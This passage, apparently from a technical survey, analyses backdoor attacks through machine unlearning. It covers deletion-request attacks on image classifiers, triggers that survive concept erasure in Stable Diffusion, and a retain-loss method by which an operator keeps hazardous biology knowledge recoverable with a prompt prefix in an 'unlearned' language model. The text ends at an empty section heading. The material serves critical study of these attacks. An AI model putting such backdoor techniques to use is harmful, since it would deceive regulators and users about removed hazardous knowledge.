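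An operator can also screen deletion requests. One filter checks how the separate networks of a sharded model respond to the examples a user wants deleted. On street signs, with three networks, it reduced the attack's success rate after deletion from 100% to 1.68%, but on CIFAR-10 the rate fell only from 99.98% to 92.09%.

### Deleting ordinary images

A filter that looks for triggers in the forget set will find nothing if the attacker asks the operator to delete ordinary images. Liu, Wang and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024) that such requests can be enough by themselves, with no poisoned data at all. They exploit the way an approximate method changes the weights. The simplest one they tested takes a single step of gradient ascent on the forget set:

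$$\Theta^u = \Theta^* + \mu \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_u} \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta^*}(x), y\right)$$

Whoever chooses the forget set $\mathcal{D}_u$ chooses which gradients enter the sum, and so has some control over how the weights change. The attacker searches for a set of images to forget and a faint pattern such that, after unlearning, the network gives the attacker's label to images with the pattern and the correct label to images without it. Another term in the objective keeps the forget set small.

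An attacker who owned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images reached a success rate of 72.3% by having 2.1% of the training set deleted. Clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 87.1%. An attacker who owned half the images reached 92.3% with 4.1% deleted, but clean accuracy fell to 78.9%, a drop most operators would notice.

The researchers compared these results with a baseline of random deletions and random patterns, which succeeded about 2% of the time. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the deletions from that of the optimised pattern, which may partly be an adversarial example that would have fooled the original network too. They also tested the attack without poison only on approximate unlearning methods. Retraining without a few per cent of the clean images would probably not create a backdoor.

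*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that combines poisoned training data with requests to delete clean data. The attacker puts a faint trigger on some images of the target class and, as camouflage, on some images of other classes, all with their correct labels. The attacker then asks the operator to unlearn clean versions of the camouflage images, which weakens the trigger's link to the other classes but leaves its link to the target class. With about 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, unlearning raised the attack's success rate from 28.3% to between 78.2% and 92.7%, depending on the unlearning method. The best of three defences, applied before the unlearning, still left it at 59.4%.

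Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that a real service would match each request against the records the person had submitted. The clean versions were never among them, so the service should refuse. In their own attack, from July 2026, all labels are correct and the attacker deletes only images that were actually submitted. Two networks learn to generate the trigger and the camouflage while a simulation trains and unlearns a stand-in for the victim. One of the terms they minimise is

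$$1 + \frac{\langle g_c, g_{bd} \rangle}{\|g_c\| \, \|g_{bd}\|}$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient from a camouflage image and $g_{bd}$ the gradient that would teach the network the backdoor. This is gradient matching with the sign reversed, because it makes the two gradients point in opposite directions.

Zhao and colleagues also rebuilt the earlier attacks with correct labels. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after unlearning. SISA is an exact method that splits the data among several networks and retrains only those whose data has changed.

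| Attack | SISA | One-step gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Generated trigger and camouflage | 8.9% → 89.0% | 12.7% → 87.9% |
| Influence-based camouflage | 14.7% → 89.3% | 17.4% → 54.1% |
| Deleting clean images, as published | 14.3% → 83.5% | 22.8% → 41.7% |
| Deleting clean images that were in the training set | 15.8% → 76.7% | 21.3% → 39.5% |

The new attack stays better hidden before deletion and depends less on the unlearning method, but its success rate with SISA is puzzling. The attacker contributes 500 poisoned and 1,500 camouflage images, then deletes 250 of the camouflage images, which leaves 2.5 for each poisoned one. In another of the paper's tests, a ratio of only two to one held the success rate to 21.8% before any deletion. The backdoor should therefore stay mostly dormant in a model retrained at 2.5 to one, yet with SISA the success rate reached 89.0%. Gradient ascent also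 lowered clean accuracy by ten points, though Zhao and colleagues found a similar loss when they unlearned the same number of clean images.

### A backdoor that its owner removes

An attacker can also use deletion to remove a backdoor after using it. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a revocable backdoor that works from the start and disappears when the attacker has some of the poison deleted, for example just before an audit. The researchers train the trigger to succeed on a simulated backdoored model and fail on the same model after unlearning. Because these aims conflict, they remove part of the conflicting component from one gradient before each update. With neither this step nor a fixed choice of which images to poison and delete, most of the backdoor survived.

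Researchers poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 (roughly 2,500 images), all with correct labels, and later deleted 250 of them. One-step unlearning cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.36% to 25.12%. A second approximate method cut it to 4.42%, or to 0.11% with a trigger optimised for that method, but clean accuracy dropped from about 94% to 83%. The second method also cut the success rate of an existing backdoor, not designed to be revocable, from 98.53% to 17.56%, so much of the effect comes from the unlearning itself.

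The revocation seems to depend on inexact unlearning. An operator who retrained from scratch would still be training on about 2,250 poisoned images, or 4.5% of the data. Song and colleagues report a success rate of 89.93% with 3% of the data poisoned, so the attacker would have to delete far more images to remove the backdoor. With camouflage, by contrast, the backdoor returns most reliably after exact retraining.

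### How realistic the deletion service is

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is impossible if the operator offers no unlearning. They cite deletion options at Google, OpenAI and Meta, but these show only that companies accept requests to delete data. The Google example is an interface for deleting users' records from a web-analytics product. A company that deletes a record without unlearning it from the model may still activate a camouflaged backdoor the next time it retrains from scratch, but the attacker would not control the timing.

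The amount of data the attacker must supply is harder to justify. In *ReVeil*, the simplest trigger required poison equal to 1% of the clean dataset and camouflage equal to another 5%, while the most demanding required 10% and 50%. Liu and colleagues' attacker owns at least a tenth of the training data. One person might supply that much to a small company that collects pictures from its users, but could hardly supply it to a developer who trains on the open web.

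Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which unlearning algorithm the operator uses, but the attack often worked without that knowledge. When the attacker guessed wrong among three approximate methods, success rates were 68% to 78%, compared with 81% to 88% for correct guesses. Not knowing the model reduced success more, to between 22.3% and 64.8% for the attack without poison. All these deletion attacks were tested on image classifiers trained on at most about 100,000 pictures, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

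### Triggers that survive the erasure of a concept

An operator may want to remove a subject from a model rather than particular records. Concept erasure does this for text-to-image models. For example, it can adjust a model so that a prompt naming an actor no longer produces that actor's face. A text-to-image model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At step $t$, a network $\epsilon_\Theta(x_t, t, c)$ predicts the noise in the unfinished picture $x_t$, guided by the prompt $c$.

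Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, introduce the Erasure Evasion Backdoor, which ties a trigger to the concept beforehand. In their main scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned open model and a well-meaning third party erases the concept from it. Their strongest version trains the model to treat the trigger $\tau$ as the original model $\Theta^*$ treats the concept $c_e$:

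$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = \mathbb{E} \left\| \epsilon_{\Theta^*}(x_t, t, c_e) - \epsilon_\Theta(x_t, t, \tau) \right\|^2$$

Two more terms keep the model's behaviour on other prompts unchanged. The trigger in the main tests was a meaningless string of eight letters.

They erased ten celebrities and, separately, the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 from poisoned copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used an image classifier to check what the trigger produced. Three of the six erasure methods also search for other ways to generate the concept. In the last column, the attacker only supplied 1% of the fine-tuning data, as pictures of the concept with the trigger in their captions, and did not change the weights directly.

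| Erasure method | Searches for other routes | Celebrities | Objects | Objects, data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | No | 82.5% | 94.2% | 83.8% |
| ESD | No | 55.0% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| MACE | No | 49.2% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| RECE | Yes | 79.7% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| RECELER | Yes | 19.0% | 34.9% | 39.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | Yes | 57.1% | 61.6% | 28.4% |

The strongest version averaged 71.6% on objects, where chance is 10%. For celebrities, the data-only attack ranged from 80.16% against RECE to 0.32% against AdvUnlearn. RECELER resisted the strongest attack best, but it also damaged the model. Even without poison, the classifier's recognition rate for other celebrities fell from 91.6% to 67.4%.

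The attack also worked on sexual content. After RECE erased this content from a model, a detector found 52 exposed body parts in pictures generated from 931 prompts. When the model had been poisoned before the erasure and the prompts included the trigger, the detector found 819.

#### Why the search misses the trigger

Methods such as RECE search for inputs that still produce the concept, train the model against them and repeat. This widens the region around the concept's name in which erasure takes effect, so that it covers paraphrases and altered spellings. But a random string used as a trigger can lie far outside that region, and nothing about the concept indicates where to find it. After RECE, the poisoned model still drew the celebrity for 8.76% of prompts with the real name and 79.72% of prompts with the trigger.

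Whether the backdoor survives erasure also depends on where the attacker puts the link. Text-to-image models first convert the prompt into a list of numbers with a text encoder. One version of the backdoor alters only this encoder, so that the trigger produces numbers similar to those for the celebrity's name. Most erasure methods change later parts of the model and block these numbers whether they come from the name or the trigger, which stops this backdoor almost completely. AdvUnlearn changes the encoder itself, and the same backdoor survived it 44% of the time for celebrities and 83% for objects. The strongest version spreads the link through the whole noise-predicting network, so a single correction is unlikely to reach all of it. This version also survived on the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1, with success rates of 71% to 91% against the three methods that could be run there.

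Poisoning can leave signs. In some tests, erasure also became less effective for the real name, and a monitor of the model's internal activity distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones fairly well. Someone with a clean copy of the model can also compare the weights, although Braun and colleagues found that this exposed the strongest version of their attack less clearly than a cruder one.

#### Who would be fooled

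This attack requires someone to start from the attacker's copy of the model and erase a concept the attacker guessed in advance. Guessing is easy for concepts such as nudity or a famous face, and users don't need to be able to request deletions. People do download modified models from public repositories, but an operator who starts from the original developer's files avoids the versions of the attack that alter weights.

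An attacker who wants the forbidden pictures for private use has little need for the backdoor, because anyone can download the poisoned model before the concept is erased. The backdoor is more useful against a website that offers only the cleaned model, where it would let people with the trigger produce pictures the operator believes the model can no longer make.

The data-only version could reach the original developer, but Braun and colleagues poisoned at least 1% of the data in their main experiments, which don't show whether a few hundred pictures would be enough. In every dataset that Carlini and colleagues examined, $1,000 spent on expired domains would have bought control of less than 1%. The attacker must also control the captions, which contain the trigger, so a small fine-tuning collection is a more plausible target.

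## How a backdoor is written into the unlearning objective

A dishonest operator who carries out the unlearning can build a backdoor into it directly, without the deletion requests or previously planted triggers that attackers use against an honest operator. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026) was the first paper to do this to a language model. The attack adds a few examples to one of the two loss terms in the unlearning objective, and its success depends on choosing the right term.

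### Two losses

Unlearning for a language model usually starts from the trained weights and minimises

$$\ell_f(\Theta; \mathcal{D}_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\Theta; \mathcal{D}_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ decreases as the model forgets the forget set $\mathcal{D}_u$. The retain loss $\ell_r$ increases if the model's behavior on the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$ changes, and $\gamma$ is the weight on this loss. With $\gamma = 0$, the objective has no penalty for forgetting everything else as well.

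In practice the retain set is a small stand-in for everything the model should keep. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test case, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The forget set consists of technical documents on biology or computer security, and the retain set is usually Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

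#### Making an answer less likely

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed, which gives gradient ascent. Suppose the model gives an answer with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where the score $a$ starts at 3, so $P$ starts at 95%. Each step of gradient ascent lowers $a$ by the step size times $1 - P$. That factor is 0.05 at the start, reaches 0.88 once $P$ has dropped to 12%, and then approaches 1. Training therefore pushes hardest on answers the model has already forgotten, and damages whatever else depends on the same weights.

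Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". In their tests, gradient ascent on its own soon reduced the model's general performance to zero and its answers to gibberish. Their replacement, NPO, adapts direct preference optimisation by dropping the preferred answer from each pair and keeping the comparison with the starting model $\pi_0$:

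$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_u} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\Theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Lowering this loss makes the answer $y$ less likely than it was in the original model. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\Theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\Theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_0(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

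which is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets. With $\beta = 0.7$, an answer at a hundredth of its original probability has a weight of about 0.08, so training mostly leaves it alone. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

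They also trained a model on biographies of 200 invented authors and tried to make it forget 20 of them. Only NPO combined with a retain loss came acceptably close to a retrained model and kept most of the model's other abilities. To their surprise, giving the retain loss more weight also improved the forgetting, up to a point. They guess that the retain loss preserves the form of a fluent answer, so that NPO changes only the facts in it.

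#### Scrambling what the model computes

The second forget loss ignores the answers and works inside the model. It belongs to RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP. Let $M_\Theta(x)$ be the values that a middle layer computes for a text $x$, and $M_{\Theta_0}(x)$ the values in the original model. RMU uses

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_u} \left\| M_\Theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_r} \left\| M_\Theta(x) - M_{\Theta_0}(x) \right\|^2$$

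The vector $u$ is random but fixed during training, and $c$ sets its length. The activations for any text that resembles the forget set end up near the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive no useful information. On Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the biology and security questions from 54.4% to 28.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 56.8%.

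Those figures come from Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, who also argue that RMU and NPO do much the same thing. If a small random shift $v$ with mean zero and variance $\mu$ disturbs a representation $z$, the expected prediction loss changes by about

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\nabla_z^2 \ell\right)$$

which is an increase wherever the loss curves upwards. Scrambling would then raise the prediction loss, as NPO does directly. RMU's shift has neither a small size nor a zero mean by design, since every forget text moves towards one fixed point, so the derivation is only suggestive. The measured losses support it better. On the WMDP questions they generally rose after RMU.

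Newer methods outperform RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower scores than RMU on the hazardous questions and slightly higher scores on MMLU for both models tested. RMU is still a standard point of comparison, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on it.

### Why the poison goes into the retain loss

A forget loss trains the model away from the answers in its examples. If an attacker adds a trigger to some of those examples and leaves them in the forget set, the model learns to forget the answers with the trigger as well as without it, which is the opposite of a backdoor. More triggered examples would only make the forgetting more thorough.

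Shang and colleagues put the triggered copies into the retain loss instead:

$$\ell_f(\Theta; \mathcal{D}_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\Theta; \mathcal{D}_r \cup \mathcal{D}_p)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_p$ holds triggered copies of some of the forget examples, usually a tenth of them. The originals stay in the forget set, just as the untouched digits stayed in the BadNets training data. The paper calls the result a "poisoned forget set", which is confusing because the triggered copies never enter the forget loss.

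For NPO, the retain loss compares the model's predictions with those of the original model:

$$\ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_r \cup \mathcal{D}_p}\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\Theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. For RMU, Shang and colleagues add this term to the distance between inner representations. In both cases, the training target for a triggered text is whatever the original model computes for that text, so the attacker doesn't have to write the forbidden answers. The formula that preserves the model's grammar and arithmetic also preserves the forbidden knowledge when the trigger is present.

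### Who could carry out the attack

In Shang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the data, the model and the objective, as the trainer does in BadNets. The attacker they have in mind is a company that unlearns some material from an open-weight language model and publishes the result, saying that it has complied with a demand for deletion.

An outsider can't plant the backdoor just by contributing data to the forget set. Someone who submits triggered examples with a deletion request can't choose which loss they enter, and an honest operator will put them in the forget loss, which trains the model to forget the content that the trigger is meant to recover. In principle, an outsider could slip triggered copies into the retain set instead. That would be hard with Wikitext, because it is a fixed collection and copies of hazardous technical papers would look out of place in it.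 The published attack assumes an insider throughout.

As with concept erasure, the backdoor adds little if people can download the original model. It is more useful when the developer applies unlearning before the model's first release, or when a website runs only the cleaned version. A company might also use the backdoor to satisfy a regulator while keeping what its model learned from the deleted material.

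### Three goals and one conflict

The backdoored model has to meet three goals, each measured against a different model or dataset:

- On forget questions without the trigger, it should do as badly as an honestly unlearned model.
- On everything in the retain set, it should do about as well as an honestly unlearned model, and ideally as well as the original.
- On forget questions with the trigger, it should answer as the original model did.

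The first and third goals conflict because their inputs are almost the same. A question and its triggered copy may differ by only a few tokens, but training has to suppress the answer to one and preserve the answer to the other. Under RMU, the activations for the two texts start close together and have to end up far apart.

The one-answer example shows where the difficulty lies. Let $t$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let the score of the forgotten answer be

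$$a + bt$$

Before unlearning, $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, so the model gives the answer 95% of the time with or without the trigger. Unlearning lowers $a$ to $-2$, so without the trigger the model gives the answer 12% of the time. For the trigger to restore the 95% rate, $a + b$ must equal 3, so $b$ has to reach 5.

Each step of training on triggered copies raises $a$ and $b$ equally, because both count fully towards a triggered score. If the attacker finished the forgetting first and then trained only on triggered copies, $a$ and $b$ would each rise by 2.5. The trigger would work, but $a$ would be back at 0.5, and the model would give the answer it was meant to forget 62% of the time without any trigger. The attacker therefore has to apply both losses together. Whenever the triggered copies pull $a$ up, the forget loss pushes it down again, until $b$ accounts for the whole difference.

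With gradient ascent as the forget loss, $a$ would keep falling at an almost constant rate, and $b$ would have to keep growing to compensate. NPO slows the fall, so $b$ can catch up. A real network has no separate weight for the trigger, and in Shang and colleagues' experiments the objective above forgot less thoroughly than honest unlearning, so they added a third term.

They overstate the difference when they present this conflict as one that ordinary backdoors don't face, since BadNets also trained on pairs of nearly identical images with different labels. Backdoored unlearning differs in how much information the network needs to produce the triggered output. A backdoored sign classifier can label anything with a yellow sticker a speed limit, regardless of the rest of the sign. In backdoored unlearning, the right triggered answer depends on the question, so the model has to keep the knowledge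 that the forget loss is suppressing. The closest BadNets attack relabelled every digit as the next one up, which still required the network to recognise the digit.

| | BadNets | Backdoored unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The company that trains the network | Whoever carries out the unlearning |
| Poisoned example | An image with the trigger and a wrong label | A forget example with the trigger and its original content |
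| Loss it enters | The ordinary training loss | The retain loss |
| Output when the trigger is present | A label the attacker chose | The original model's answer |
| Check it has to pass | Accuracy on the customer's validation images | Poor scores on the forget set, good scores on the retain set |

The attacker in the right-hand column has less freedom, because the trigger can only bring back what the original model knew. The tester also knows more. Someone checking an unlearned model already has a list of the answers that should be missing and lacks only the trigger, whereas a customer checking a sign classifier has no idea what its backdoor might do.

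### Does ordinary unlearning already plant a backdoor?

Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning is a kind of backdoor training even when nobody intends an attack. In their reading, the forget set corresponds to the poisoned data, the words typical of it, which they call forget-tokens, are the triggers, and RMU's random vector is the attacker's label. Nobody has to insert a trigger, because the words are already in the text. They stress that the model only learns, by accident, to connect forget-tokens with a meaningless internal state, and gains no new malicious ability.

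If that is right, a single forget-token should disrupt the model even in a question on an unrelated topic. To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question they used with a virus name that occurs often in the WMDP forget set.

| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | Ordinary MMLU questions | With the virus name as a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| After RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% |
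| After NPO with a KL retain loss | 55.8% | 29.4% |

The original model did slightly better on the altered questions, presumably because an absurd option is easy to rule out. The unlearned models did much worse, and with NPO, accuracy was close to chance. RMU had a similar effect on Llama 3 8B, with accuracy of 60.3% on ordinary questions and 34.4% on altered ones. The damage also grew with the strength of the supposed association. A larger $c$ in RMU lowered accuracy further, and two-word phrases did more harm when they were more typical of their source documents.

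These measurements are stronger evidence than the formal argument. The analogy doesn't involve adding a trigger to the data, so its formula describes any training that uses two datasets with different targets, including much that nobody would call a backdoor, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests about explosives.

Although a forget-token is analogous to a backdoor trigger, it has the opposite effect from the trigger in Shang and colleagues' attack. Their trigger is secret and restores the forgotten knowledge, whereas a forget-token is an ordinary word, known to anyone who has read the forget set, that suppresses knowledge. The operator usually wants this suppression, and the only unintended effect is that it spreads to unrelated questions. At one point, Dang and colleagues write as though inserting forget-tokens could recover the forgotten knowledge, but in their own formulation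 those tokens trigger the suppression.

The retain loss can also be treated as a defence against the accidental backdoor. Adding a little random noise to the original model's values on retain texts, before using them as training targets, makes the unlearned model less sensitive to single words. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from 47.3% to 52.3% for RMU and from 29.4% to 48.0% for NPO. The accompanying theorem gives only a limited guarantee, since its probability that the noise cancels a forget-token's effect can never exceed one half. A dishonest operator puts the poison in this same retain loss.

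#### Hidden or erased

The argument's strongest claim is that these methods redirect knowledge without erasing it. Dang and colleagues tested this with several known techniques for recovering forgotten knowledge. In one, they compute the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations at each layer. They then remove this direction from each layer while the unlearned model answers questions.

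On the biology questions, this raised the RMU model's accuracy from 28.0% to 64.0%, close to the original model's 64.5%. One direction per layer can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so the answers must still have been in the unlearned model's weights. A direction computed from computer-security texts worked almost as well on the biology questions, raising accuracy to 61.2%, so RMU had apparently suppressed both subjects in much the same way. NPO was not much more thorough, since the direction from the security texts raised its model's biology accuracy from 28.8% to 55.5%.

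Prompting was much less effective. An automated search for a prefix that would elicit the answers raised the RMU model's score on the same questions to only 30.9%. The knowledge was still in the weights, but a tester who could only change the prompt would have seen little evidence of it.

A backdoor is easier to add if forgetting mostly moves many representations in one shared direction than it would be if forgetting had wiped the answers from the weights. The trigger only has to cancel that shared movement, rather than bring back each answer separately, and a limited number of triggered examples could teach the model to do so for the whole subject. In that case, the single number $b$ in the toy example represents the attack more accurately than it first appears to.

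## What the experiments on backdoored unlearning show

Shang and colleagues tested their attack on three benchmarks. In MUSE-Books, a model has to forget the Harry Potter novels; in MUSE-News, a collection of BBC News articles; and in WMDP-Bio, hazardous knowledge of biology. The models, each with 7 billion parameters, were ICLM for MUSE-Books, Llama 2 for MUSE-News and Zephyr for WMDP-Bio. The two MUSE models had extra training on the text they later had to forget.

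MUSE gives two scores, each out of 100. Verbatim recall measures how closely a model still reproduces the original text, and knowledge recall measures how well it answers questions about that text. WMDP measures only accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether a model could write a useful answer.

The trigger in the main tests is the phrase "current year: 2025" at the start of the prompt, and 10% of the forget set is poisoned.

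### Forgetting without the trigger, recall with it

The clearest result comes from MUSE-Books with NPO as the forget loss, where verbatim recall fell from 99.70 to 0.02 after backdoored unlearning and rose to 90.71 with the trigger. On WMDP-Bio with RMU, accuracy fell from 67.14% to 31.58% and rose to 58.13% with the trigger.

| Score, model size and method | Original | Honest unlearning | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
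|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, verbatim, NPO | 99.70 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 90.71 |
| Books, verbatim, RMU | 99.70 | 6.19 | 10.87 | 67.33 |
| Books, knowledge, NPO | 45.83 | 23.93 | 24.42 | 55.52 |
| Books, knowledge, RMU | 45.83 | 18.70 | 27.48 | 44.83 |
| News, verbatim, NPO | 56.25 | 25.27 | 0.82 | 40.69 |
| News, knowledge, NPO | 63.70 | 56.58 | 51.76 | 58.94 |
| Biology, 7 billion, RMU | 67.14% | 30.50% | 31.58% | 58.13% |
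| Biology, 7 billion, NPO | 67.14% | 22.80% | 29.07% | 38.65% |
| Biology, 14 billion, RMU | 80.54% | 29.39% | 34.57% | 69.78% |
| Biology, 14 billion, NPO | 80.54% | 39.43% | 42.44% | 62.74% |

The trigger raised every score in the table, but by very different amounts. On the biology questions with the 7-billion-parameter model, it recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy under RMU and only about a quarter under NPO. For RMU on MUSE-News, which the table leaves out, recovery was slight. An earlier version of the paper reported a much stronger result for that case, but five of its six numbers were identical to those for RMU on MUSE-Books, so they were probably copied by mistake.

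The MUSE-News test of knowledge recall is also weak, because NPO unlearning without a backdoor lowered the score only from 63.70 to 56.58. This left little for the trigger to restore.

A high score on triggered questions isn't a pure measure of recovered memory. With the trigger, the NPO model scored 55.52 for knowledge recall on MUSE-Books, while the original model scored only 46.28 on the same triggered questions. Training on triggered text rewarded the model only for matching the original, not for exceeding it. The training may also have changed the style of the answers in a way that raises the score, or the gap may be partly chance, since the tables give single figures without a range over repeated runs.

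According to the paper's abstract, the backdoored models behave "indistinguishably from a normally unlearned model" when the trigger is absent. The NPO scores on MUSE-Books nearly fit that description, but with RMU on the same benchmark, the backdoored model's knowledge recall was almost nine points higher than the normally unlearned model's. On MUSE-News, the backdoored NPO model reproduced far less of the text than the normally unlearned one.

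Individual answers can differ even when the scores match. When asked which class Professor McGonagall taught, the NPO model without a backdoor produced a row of commas, while the backdoored one answered "Gryffindor". With the trigger, the backdoored model gave the right answer, "Transfiguration". Someone with both models could tell them apart, but an outside tester usually has only the one the company published.

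Unlearning also somewhat reduced other abilities. On the general exam MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.48% originally, 57.46% after RMU without a backdoor and 54.02% after backdoored RMU. NPO lowered the score further, to 48.01% without a backdoor and two points less with one.

For Qwen2.5, the 14-billion-parameter model in the table, the trigger recovered at least as large a share of the lost accuracy as it did for Zephyr. This is some evidence that the attack isn't limited to very small models. But the two models come from different families, so comparing them can't establish a trend with size, and both are far smaller than the models companies now sell.

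On computer-security questions, the trigger raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.74% to 37.90%, close to the original model's 40.68%. The original model was only about 16 points better than guessing, so there was little accuracy to recover.

### Why the trigger has to come first

Shang and colleagues also trained models with the trigger in the middle or at the end of the prompt. These are the MUSE-Books results for NPO:

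| Position of the trigger | Knowledge, no trigger | Knowledge, trigger | Verbatim, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24.42 | 55.52 | 90.71 |
| Middle | 29.73 | 29.95 | 1.47 |
| End | 37.85 | 17.48 | 0.45 |

A trigger in the middle had almost no effect. A trigger at the end made the answers worse, and the model also forgot less well without it, so the attack failed both with and without the trigger. The pattern was similar for two other triggers, a row of exclamation marks and the phrase "step-by-step". Verbatim recall rose to 57.24 with the exclamation marks at the start and 79.52 with "step-by-step" at the start, but stayed below 1 when either was placed elsewhere. Knowledge recall dropped from 38.04 to 0.32 with "step-by-step" at the end. Perhaps any stray phrase between a question and its answer would confuse this model, but the paper reports the original model's scores with a trigger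 only once, not for each position.

Ordinary backdoors, by contrast, worked about equally well wherever the trigger stood. For comparison, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 2 7B Chat, without any unlearning, and placed a nonsense trigger word at each of the three positions. In three of the four tasks (mislabelling the sentiment of a text, slanting the sentiment of an answer and refusing a request), the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time at every position. In the fourth, complying with harmful requests, it succeeded 31% to 36% of the time, against about 25% without the trigger, and putting the word at the start gave no advantage.

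They conclude that the trigger's position matters because of the unlearning objective. The comparison supports this, but it also changes the model and the task. A backdoor that always refuses only has to produce one response, whereas the unlearning backdoor has to recover a different passage for every prompt. A closer control would be an ordinary backdoor that makes a model recite particular passages, tested with the trigger in each of the three positions.

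Further tests moved or reworded the trigger after training. "Today's year:2025" and "current yr: 2025" worked almost as well as the original, with verbatim recall of about 89. Extra tokens in front of the trigger were much more damaging:

| Irrelevant tokens before the trigger | Knowledge recall | Verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.52 | 90.71 |
| 3 | 42.05 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 30.13 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 27.63 | 1.03 |

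A chat service normally puts its own instructions and markers before the user's text, so a user can't place the trigger at the very start of the input. The attack as published would probably fail on such a service, unless the attacker had trained the backdoor with the same text in front. Someone who runs the published weights on their own computer can put the trigger first.

An operator could also add a few meaningless tokens to every prompt as a simple precaution. With seven of them, knowledge recall with the trigger was within about three points of recall without it. However, an attacker who expected this could train with the trigger at varying distances from the start, and nobody has reported whether that works.

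### Attention sinks

The explanation that Shang and colleagues offer concerns how a language model distributes its attention. In each attention head, the position $i$ collects information from the positions up to and including itself:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \leq i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \leq i} A_{ij} = 1$$

The value vector $v_j$ holds the information that token $j$ can contribute, and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the fraction of it added at position $i$. The weights at each position must add up to 1. Every later position can attend to the first tokens, which in practice receive far more attention than their meaning warrants. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

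A sink can receive a lot of attention and still have little influence, because the contribution of token $j$ has length $A_{ij}\|v_j\|$. If a sink receives 80% of the attention but its value vector has length 0.1, it contributes 0.08, the same as an ordinary token with 8% of the attention and a value vector of length 1. If training then lengthens the sink's value vector to 0.5, its contribution rises to 0.4 without any change in attention. A trigger in a sink position already receives much of the attention from the rest of the text, so training only has to change its value vector.

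Measurements of attention weights and value vectors support this account. The researchers measured how much adding the trigger to 256 forget examples changed the attention weights, averaged over all heads in layer 31. Attention to a trigger at the start rose markedly more in the backdoored model than in the original, while a trigger in the middle had a much weaker effect. When the trigger was present, the value vectors at the first eight positions were also longer in the backdoored model than in the original.

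The rise in attention alone is weak evidence for the role of sinks, since it also occurs in ordinary backdoors, where position didn't matter. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured attention in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and found that it concentrated on the trigger's tokens in backdoored versions but not in clean ones.

A more direct test is to mask the attention sinks in the finished backdoored model. With the sinks masked, triggered verbatim recall on MUSE-Books fell from 90.71 to 0.14, but triggered knowledge recall fell only from 55.52 to 40.77. That is still well above the unmasked model's 24.42 without the trigger, so the model could apparently recover some knowledge without relying on the sinks. However, masking also weakened the forgetting itself, which raised recall without the trigger and may explain part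 of the difference.

The masking test is also hard to interpret because the trigger occupies the sink positions. Masking them hides the trigger from the rest of the model, which would weaken any backdoor. The test with extra tokens is also inconclusive. Three tokens push the trigger only partly out of the first eight positions, yet they destroyed verbatim recall. Every triggered example in training had the phrase at the very start, so the model may simply have learned that exact position. Attention sinks are a plausible reason why the start works best, but these experiments don't rule out simpler explanations.

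### Matching the value vectors

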